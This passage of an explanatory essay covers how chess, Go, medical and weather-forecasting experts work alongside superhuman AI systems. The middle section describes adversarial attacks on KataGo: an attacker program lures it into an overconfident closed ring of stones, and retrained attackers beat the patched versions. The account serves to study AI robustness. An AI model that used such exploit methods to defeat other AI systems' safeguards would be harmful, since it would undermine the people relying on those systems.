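Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. With those counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least 0.3, which makes the result much less certain.

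A bigger difficulty is the lack of a control group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles or none. The test of the computer student did include such a comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although they think players this strong already do so. They call the result a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows the kind of thing there was to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that a black pawn would advance to attack it, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that the black pawn had moved one square, which weakened the defence of Black's king. White could then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice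 would lose without the pawn move.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but the grandmaster was surprised to see them used together in a position where people would normally just develop their pieces. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards.

The players called various ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural". One player could explain in detail why a queen move in one puzzle was useful, including the pawn advance it prepared. But one comment was that the positions were "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do", and another was that an idea was hard to spot even after seeing AlphaZero's solution.

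Nobody could say exactly what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues describe them, but admit that it isn't clear what AlphaZero detects in common among the puzzles for one concept. The grandmasters may therefore have been able to use an idea in new positions but not explain it, and understanding requires both. They also had no chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

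The problem may not be unique to AlphaZero. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

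### Did Go players learn or memorise?

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for years, which amounts to a much larger, uncontrolled version of the grandmasters' experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had found most of the learning from AI.

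Researchers graded each move by professional Go players with KataGo, a superhuman Go program that anyone can download. If KataGo's preferred move gave the player a 55% chance of winning and the player's actual move gave 52%, the move lost three percentage points and scored 97 out of 100. The quality of professional play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory in 2016. It rose sharply after that victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

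The researchers measured a game's novelty by how early its sequence of moves departed from every previous game in their database. This departure should come later as the database grows, because more sequences have already been played, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved play partly by encouraging players to try new moves, and their estimates give this some support. Before AlphaGo, the move that first departed from earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, it was only 0.09 points worse, having improved by 1.11 points while other moves improved by 0.60. But each game has only one such move, so the other moves account for nearly all of the total improvement.

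Players could have achieved much of this by memorising what a program does. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. Among the 60% that didn't, quality rose by a similar amount.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, which leaves little to memorise. Quality still rose between moves 21 and 50.
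- Quality also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would have stopped being useful.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the database, as if they had come before AlphaGo, hardly changed the rise in novelty. Players were therefore not just repeating openings from such games.

Memorising, then, may well be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. A player who had learned some general rules of thumb from a program would pass all of these tests, whether or not they could say why the rules work. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that seeing an AI's reasoning as well as its moves seems to help people play better.

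The cause of the improvement is less certain than its timing. Professional players all gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without them. KataGo also rates highly the moves that similar programs would play. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play.

### More complicated games, but perhaps fewer patterns

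Later work qualifies the view that AI freed players from tradition. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Go openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo and then settled down, and evidence that play in board games has converged on fewer patterns since AI arrived. This convergence is possible even if games are more novel by Shin and colleagues' measure, which compares a game with past games, because a game can depart early from all previous games and still resemble others played in the same year.

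Cerioli and colleagues measured how much the different fights on a Go board depend on each other. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas had prospects that changed together. Repeating this many times produced a network of links between the groups and areas. They measured the network's overall strength by the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which they called tension. When tension is high, a single move can affect several fights at once.

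In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its earlier level. The rise began before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't have started it, although it may have sped it up. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began soon after the first strong programs of an older type, such as Crazy Stone, appeared.

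Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games because beginners leave untidy local fights all over the board, and random moves produce even more, so high tension alone is not a sign of skill. Modern professionals have learned to keep whole-board conflicts open, as the strongest programs do, but they still can't handle the resulting complicated positions as well as the programs. In balanced positions, people's error rates rise steadily through the late middle of the game, while those of the tournament programs seem to stay low.

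### The ring that KataGo can't see

KataGo is far stronger than any professional on average, but an amateur can learn to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program won with an odd strategy that exploits one weakness. It gets KataGo to build a closed ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo overestimates how safe the ring is and loses all of it.

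More search didn't stop the attack on KataGo. Search is measured in visits, and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play, but the attacker could still win when KataGo used ten million. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Leela Zero, FineArt and three other programs with the same weakness.

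*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already begun using one of them in December 2022, adding examples of the ring to the program's training. The improved KataGo defended well against the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further, it learned to form larger rings and won 56% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search visits per move.

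Another new attacker exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched further.

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers it had met in training, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness, but ring attacks beat that program too.

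The researchers now suspect that the training method causes the weakness. A program that learns by playing itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so that opponent never exploits them. None of the repairs had worked by May 2024, the date of the newest network tested, and the results don't show whether later versions of KataGo still have the weakness.

The ring is easy for people to understand, and Tseng and colleagues say that a novice can easily learn to defend against it. A Go player supervising KataGo could therefore correct this mistake with confidence, which is the kind of intervention that Peng and colleagues' theorem allows. But it took a program trained to attack KataGo to expose the weakness, and an expert who judged KataGo by its average results would have had no reason to suspect it.

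### What players are paid for

A cheap program finds better chess moves than a grandmaster, so nobody needs to pay a grandmaster to find them. Professional players earn money from contests against other people, under rules that ban engines during play. Online chess sites use software to detect players who break these rules. Machines have both helped the profession and taken work from it. Kasparov notes that a talented child no longer needs a professional trainer from an early age, because a top-level opponent is available at home. He also observed in 2010 that many chess professionals were taking up poker, which paid better.

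Chess and Go spectators and sponsors want to know which person will win, so human contests still matter to them even though machines play better. Most experts don't have this protection. For example, a patient who wants a correct diagnosis has little reason to prefer a less accurate one just because it came from a person.

Even correspondence players, whose rules allow engines, have kept competing. Tani reports that entries to the preliminary rounds of the world championship rose by almost 23% in 2026, despite the many draws in the final. At its 2023 congress, the federation considered changing what counts as success by introducing a new tiebreaker, which Edwards hopes will make the games more competitive.

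That is a rare case of people reconsidering the goal of chess. The rules normally settle the goal, which allowed AlphaZero to learn from the results of its games without human examples. Schut and colleagues point out that even in chess, people's aims differ a little from what the machine is trained to do, because a human player may choose a move to trouble a tired opponent rather than the best move on the board. In most expert work the differences are much larger. In the bus example, the planner can't simulate a million timetables and pick the best one until the town has decided whether cutting four minutes from the average journey is worth losing the evening service to the hospital.

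## Medical diagnosis: doctors working with systems that are more accurate

In chess, a stronger program can grade every move, but doctors rarely have a comparable way to check a diagnosis. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and when there is one, doctors mainly order it for patients they already suspect are ill. Researchers who want to know whether a doctor improves on a more accurate machine must therefore decide whose answer counts as correct.

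### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

In their study of radiologists, first released in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. The specialists examined the records of 324 past patients at Stanford and gave a probability for each condition. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average probability was above 50%. The main results held under several other definitions, including one that left out doubtful cases.

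The researchers then had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from these patients. Most of them worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task resembled their normal work. For each condition, the radiologists moved a slider to give its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. Each radiologist worked under all four arrangements. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it used only the image. The history included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. It can matter a good deal because a white patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while its absence makes cancer more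 likely.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with the AI using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' estimates with the AI's scored 0.88. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained information that the AI's lacked, and in principle the two together could be more accurate than either alone.

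The patient's history brought the radiologists' probability estimates about 4% closer to the panel's verdicts. The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average this didn't bring them significantly closer to the panel's verdicts.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it ruled out a condition with high confidence, but less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

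### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined their own opinion with the AI's evidence. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give both sources a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26.

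The AI's predictions sometimes did harm because doctors treated them as independent evidence, even though they were based on the same X-ray the doctors had seen. Giving the predictions too little weight can't explain the harm, because a doctor who adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up better off.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will, with the weights above, go from 40% to about 50%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's, which may be a reason to go below 40%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI as independent moved radiologists in the wrong direction,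 so that seeing its prediction made them less accurate.

The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If missing a case of the main condition they studied costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all the X-rays. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should read more of them, up to about half, and should read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction.

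If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would instead be best for them to use the AI in most cases where a missed diagnosis would do serious harm. Training might help them do this, and 48% of them already did better with the AI than without it. But the radiologists' advantage came partly from the patient's history, which CheXpert was not given. Privacy rules make such records hard to collect for training AI, and a newer system that could use them might leave the radiologist with less to add.

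### Physicians with GPT-4, and later trials

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

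Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% should be treated with caution because it comes from three runs on six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The scoring rewarded complete lists of findings as well as correct diagnoses, and physicians had about nine minutes per case, which may have favoured a model that writes quickly. Physicians may have gained little because they wrote poor prompts, held on to a first impression or rejected correct suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

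The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is far weaker than current models. Later trials found that physicians could gain more from a language model:

- **Planning treatment.** In a trial with 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about patient care by 6.5 percentage points, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They also took about two minutes longer per case.
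- **A model set up to collaborate.** *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, reports that physicians did better with it than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion. But the trial didn't show that they did better than the AI alone.
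- **Physicians trained to use AI.** In Pakistan, physicians with GPT-4o scored 71%, against 43% for those with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial.

All participants in the Pakistani trial received training before they were divided into groups, according to the abstract of *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The large gain therefore reflects the effect of GPT-4o on trained physicians' performance, and the trial did not measure the effect of the training itself. The control group's low score also left more room for improvement than in the American trial.

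Wrong advice from AI made physicians less accurate even when they had AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan, which compared physicians who received some erroneous recommendations with others who received error-free ones. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower in the first group, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this research.

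*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that supporting citations made physicians more willing to accept a language model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. With the model's help, the accuracy of the 46 physicians in the study rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, physicians adopted the correct answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one.

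### Diagnosis one question at a time

A written case gives the physician most of the relevant findings at the start. With a real patient, the physician has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and each answer affects the next decision. Microsoft built a simulation of this process, called sequential diagnosis, from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It also built a system, MAI-DxO, to solve the cases.

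In the simulation described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the physician or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. At each step they can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and gives out only what they request.

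In early trials, physicians often ordered tests that the published case didn't mention, and when the Gatekeeper replied that a result was unavailable, they could tell they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. When physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, they flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

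A second language model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale written by physicians. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, meaning the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The simulation also adds up the price of the tests and charges $300 for each visit. This total cost also represents other burdens, such as pain and delay.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Another picks tests that would best distinguish between them, while a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth rejects expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the reasoning for consistency. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

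In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of cases right by itself, at an average cost of $7,850. Inside MAI-DxO, it got 79.9% right at an average cost of $2,397. The panel therefore cut o3's average cost by more than two-thirds but barely improved its accuracy, although it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it got 80% right and the physicians 47%.

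The choice of physicians probably widened the gap on the journal's cases. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases this difficult. The objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 percentage points.

The simulation also left out much of a physician's work. Nobody had to examine a patient or get a clear account from one who was confused or frightened, because the Gatekeeper supplied the findings in clinical language. Every case from the journal ended in a diagnosis, so those cases couldn't show how often the system would find disease in healthy people. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients.

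The published comparisons tested MAI-DxO only against physicians who worked without it, so they can't show whether a physician using it would improve its diagnoses. A physician might correct its diagnosis in some of the 20% of emergency cases that it got wrong, but would first have to recognise that the diagnosis was wrong. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

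### Letting the machine decide how many doctors look

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that, in the AI group, a commercial program scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

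Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. The reading could have fallen by about half at most, since a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. False alarms didn't increase. According to the medical reference service epocrates, specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear, was 98.5% both with and without AI.

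Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. The researchers therefore also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. Screening missed some of these cancers.

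The final results appeared in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Each group had about 53,000 women, so that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The researchers designed the trial to test whether screening with AI was worse by more than a set margin, and it wasn't. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, so the result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, but those percentages are based on even fewer cancers.

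MASAI tested a division of labour in which the AI directs the radiologists' attention, and the results were at least as good with less human reading. It didn't test whether radiologists improve the AI's decisions, because neither group relied on AI alone. Someone still had to choose the score at which a woman gets a second reader, which was 10. A lower threshold might catch a few more cancers but would take more of the radiologists' time. People have to decide whether that is worth it, because the answer doesn't follow from the AI's accuracy.

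### One risk, two decisions

The same kind of choice arises for a single patient. Agarwal and colleagues use a standard rule, which is to act if the odds of disease are greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they don't.

Suppose an AI examines scans of two patients and correctly estimates that each has a 4% risk of cancer. The doctor could take a biopsy, removing some tissue for testing. One patient is 45 and healthy. For her, missing a cancer would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The other is 86, has severe heart disease and takes drugs that make bleeding dangerous. A biopsy is riskier for him, and a slow cancer might never affect him, so he considers missing a cancer only ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

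The table measures harm in units of one unnecessary biopsy for that patient. Like the rule above, it assigns no harm to a correct decision.

| | Patient aged 45 | Patient aged 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a missed cancer | 50 | 10 |
| Expected harm without a biopsy | 4% × 50 = 2.0 | 4% × 10 = 0.4 |
| Expected harm with a biopsy | 96% × 1 = 0.96 | 96% × 1 = 0.96 |
| Risk above which a biopsy is worthwhile | 1 in 51, or about 2% | 1 in 11, or about 9% |
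| Better choice at a risk of 4% | Biopsy | No biopsy |

Both patients have a predicted risk of 4%, and their different decisions are both right. A doctor who gave everyone with that risk the same advice would be wrong about one of them, however accurate the AI was. The difference between the patients is a matter of judgment in the economists' sense.

A better AI can still reduce how often this judgment matters. The patients' priorities affect the choice only when the risk is between about 2% and 9%. If further analysis of the scans lowered the risk to 1%, neither patient should have a biopsy, and if it raised the risk to 20%, both should. As predictions get closer to 0% or 100%, fewer patients will fall in that range. But patients who turn out to have cancer then face treatment decisions that also depend on their priorities.

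The doctor doesn't have to make this judgment either. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies that they would recommend follow-up when the probability is above one third. The radiologists applied this standard to people they had never met. The patients in the example know how much they fear a missed cancer or a biopsy. A good doctor can help them work this out and explain the likely consequences, but the trials described above didn't test whether doctors do this better than an AI.

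### Whether doctors lose skill

A doctor who relies on a machine may get worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out such growths. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of this kind in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

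These were experienced doctors, so the drop is worrying. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed when the doctors started using AI. The study also covers only a few months, so it can't show whether the loss lasts or whether occasional practice without AI would prevent it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully, and agreement rates can't distinguish between the two. Individual radiologists also differed, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting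 nearly all of them.

### Radiologists' jobs and pay

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "we should stop training radiologists now", because AI would surpass them within five years. He was partly right about accuracy, since CheXpert, released in 2019, outperformed most of the radiologists it was compared with. But radiologists were still in demand in 2025, when Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay was about $520,000, some 48% higher than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at record levels.

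These figures don't show that AI raised demand for radiologists, because demand for scans was growing anyway, and legal and regulatory obstacles have kept most approved AI tools in a supporting role. Radiologists also do more than read scans. In a news release that AJMC quotes, Jessie Gommers, lead author on the final MASAI paper, said AI could free them for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

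In the study of lung clots, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the number of scans rose by 16%, while the number each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled. Patient mortality didn't change. If both figures cover the same work, far fewer radiologists were reading these scans by the end, although the hospitals may have reorganised the work for other reasons. Hospitals with a growing backlog can use this higher productivity to read more scans, but once they have cleared the backlog, they could employ fewer radiologists.

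## Weather forecasting: from making the forecast to explaining it

Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, so a forecast is much easier to grade than a diagnosis. American forecasters have kept scores since before computers were useful to them, and the records show how the forecasters' accuracy changed as computers improved.

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells. It starts from an estimate of the current temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each cell, and solves the equations that govern the atmosphere to calculate how these will change. *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) shows that the national centre's 30-hour pressure charts improved dramatically from 1958, when model results began to arrive in time for its forecasters to use. Many experienced forecasters had wrongly predicted, when such models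 appeared in the 1950s, that they would never produce a decent forecast.

The early models were too coarse to predict the temperature at a particular airport, so people still had to work out the local weather. In 1972 the US National Weather Service began routinely supplying Model Output Statistics (MOS), which uses past cases to convert a model's output into local forecasts. Forecasters could now start a shift with a finished forecast for their area and either change it or pass it on.

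### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, head of scientific services for the Weather Service's western region, noticed that many forecasters were just passing on the computer's forecast. They could arrive at work, put it into words and go home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly, and he thought it was already making some forecasts worse.

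Snellman blamed management as much as the machines. Forecasters who departed from the computer's forecast were usually criticised if they were wrong but seldom praised if they were right. Some managers wanted people to handle only the first few hours of a forecast and leave the rest to the computer unless something critical came up. Snellman compared this to asking an athlete to play in important games without ever practising. Researchers now have a similar worry about doctors who rely on AI.

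As a remedy, his region began grading each office's rain forecasts in December 1975. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better: on a rainy day, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Every week the region ranked its offices by how much they had beaten MOS. That winter the offices issued the best rain forecasts in the region's history, and their lead over MOS, which had been shrinking, grew again.

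This was one winter, with no comparison region, and Snellman badly wanted the programme to succeed. Still, it suggests that forecasters had lost some of their margin through lack of effort.

His figures for airports show that the comparison depends heavily on the choice of score. When the cloud base fell below 1,000 feet, which matters a great deal to pilots, forecasters had predicted it 28% of the time and MOS 11%. Yet the two were about equal on the Weather Service's standard score, which gave little weight to differences among the worst conditions. The detection rates don't settle which was better either, because forecasters can catch more low cloud simply by predicting it more often.

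### How the margin disappeared

The most thorough later comparison is *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014). The center is the part of the Weather Service that forecasts rain and temperature for the whole country. The researchers judged rain forecasts by the threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of heavy rain divided by the number of times heavy rain was forecast, observed or both.

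| Forecast | Compared with | Forecasters' result |
|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain in the first day, 1993–2012 | Two American models | 20–40% better |
| The same, 2008–2012 | The main European model | 5–15% better |
| The same, 2012 | An automated combination of models | No significant difference |
| Maximum temperature 3–7 days ahead, 2007–2012 | MOS, issued four hours later | 4–5% better |
| Maximum temperature 5–7 days ahead, 2012 | The European ensemble, corrected for bias | Significantly worse |

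An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and its average is usually more accurate than a single forecast. To correct for bias, a program keeps an estimate of how far the model is usually off at each place. After each forecast it takes 98% of the old estimate, adds 2% of the latest error, and subtracts the result from the next forecast. If a model has usually been 3 degrees too warm in some valley and is 5 degrees too warm today, the estimate rises to 3.04 degrees.

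The automated rain forecast also imitated forecasters by leaning towards a smooth average of all the models where they disagreed, and by keeping more of the detail from the sharpest models where they agreed.

These results suggest that much of the forecasters' lead had come from blending and correcting the models' biases. Beyond 36 hours, their rain forecasts were almost entirely blends of several models, so comparing them with any one model partly measured the benefit of blending. The lead disappeared once a program did the blending and corrected the biases. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, the forecasters would have done better on average to pass on the corrected European forecast unchanged, the practice Snellman had warned them against.

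Forecasters improved MOS temperature forecasts by about 15% on average when they changed them by at least 8°F, compared with about 5% for small changes. This is consistent with overrides helping only if the person knows when to make them. But MOS was not the best automated forecast available, and the researchers didn't test whether large changes to the best one would also have helped. Forecasters also had no advantage over the automated combination in predicting extreme rain of three inches or more in a day.

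Snellman was right that the machine's share of the work would grow. Over thirty years, forecasters' lead over the statistical guidance for temperature shrank, although it recovered a little after 2005. In rain forecasting, the center's scores rose and fell from year to year almost exactly as the models' did. But he was wrong to expect forecasts to get worse, because the models improved so much. By 2012, a seven-day forecast of maximum temperature was as accurate as a three-day forecast had been in the late 1980s. More engaged forecasters might have done better still.

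Novak and colleagues found it "difficult to envision" people continuing to make forecasts more accurate. They still saw a role for forecasters in unusual weather, where a program has too few past cases to learn its own errors.

### Models that learn from past weather

The newest weather models, such as GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), are neural networks. They have learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they do not solve the equations that physical models use. They can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip, whereas a physical model needs a supercomputer. Most still start from an estimate of the current weather that a physical model helped produce.

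GraphCast gives a single forecast, while GenCast gives an ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared an operational version of GenCast and a newer DeepMind model, WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble. On a score that compares the whole range of predicted temperatures with what happened, GenCast was 17% better than the physical ensemble three days ahead, and WeatherNext 2 was 25% better. A standard statistical correction improved the physical ensemble by 14%, so forecasting centres could already get some of the same kind of improvement with less effort.

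Average scores are a poor guide to how well a model performs on the days when forecasts matter most. A machine-learning model might fail on weather more extreme than anything in its training data, and this would be an obvious case for relying on a person or a physical model.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a place on land broke the record set there between 1979 and 2017. GraphCast and two Chinese AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, had larger errors on these records than ECMWF's high-resolution physical model at nearly all lead times, even though they mostly did better on ordinary days. The further the weather went past the old record, the more the AI models underestimated how extreme it would be.

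Wessel and colleagues object that the two kinds of model were producing different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C, and the local record is 39°C. Training penalises these AI models by the square of their error, and the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the average, 38°C. A model trained this way won't predict a record, even though the chance of one is 50%. A single run of a physical model produces one possible outcome, so it will predict a record about half the time.

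This may not explain the whole result. Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold at which a forecast counted as predicting a record. That should help a model that is merely too cautious, but the physical model still did better than GraphCast. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a statistical method to judge how much information each model's single forecast contained. By that measure, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking changed little at record-breaking thresholds.

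Ensembles avoid the problem because they give the probability of a record. For record heat in 2022, WeatherNext 2's Brier score three days ahead was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of the physical ensemble's forecasts, compared with between 9% and 21% for the two AI models. All 50 physical forecasts for London on 19 July 2022 were still too cool twelve hours ahead.

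How the AI models compare with the physical ensemble depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. An older reconstruction contains 622,799, and only 317,268 records appear in both. Against the older data, the physical ensemble did better than the AI models on some scores. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, by 7% to 19%, but about half of the stations' records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles.

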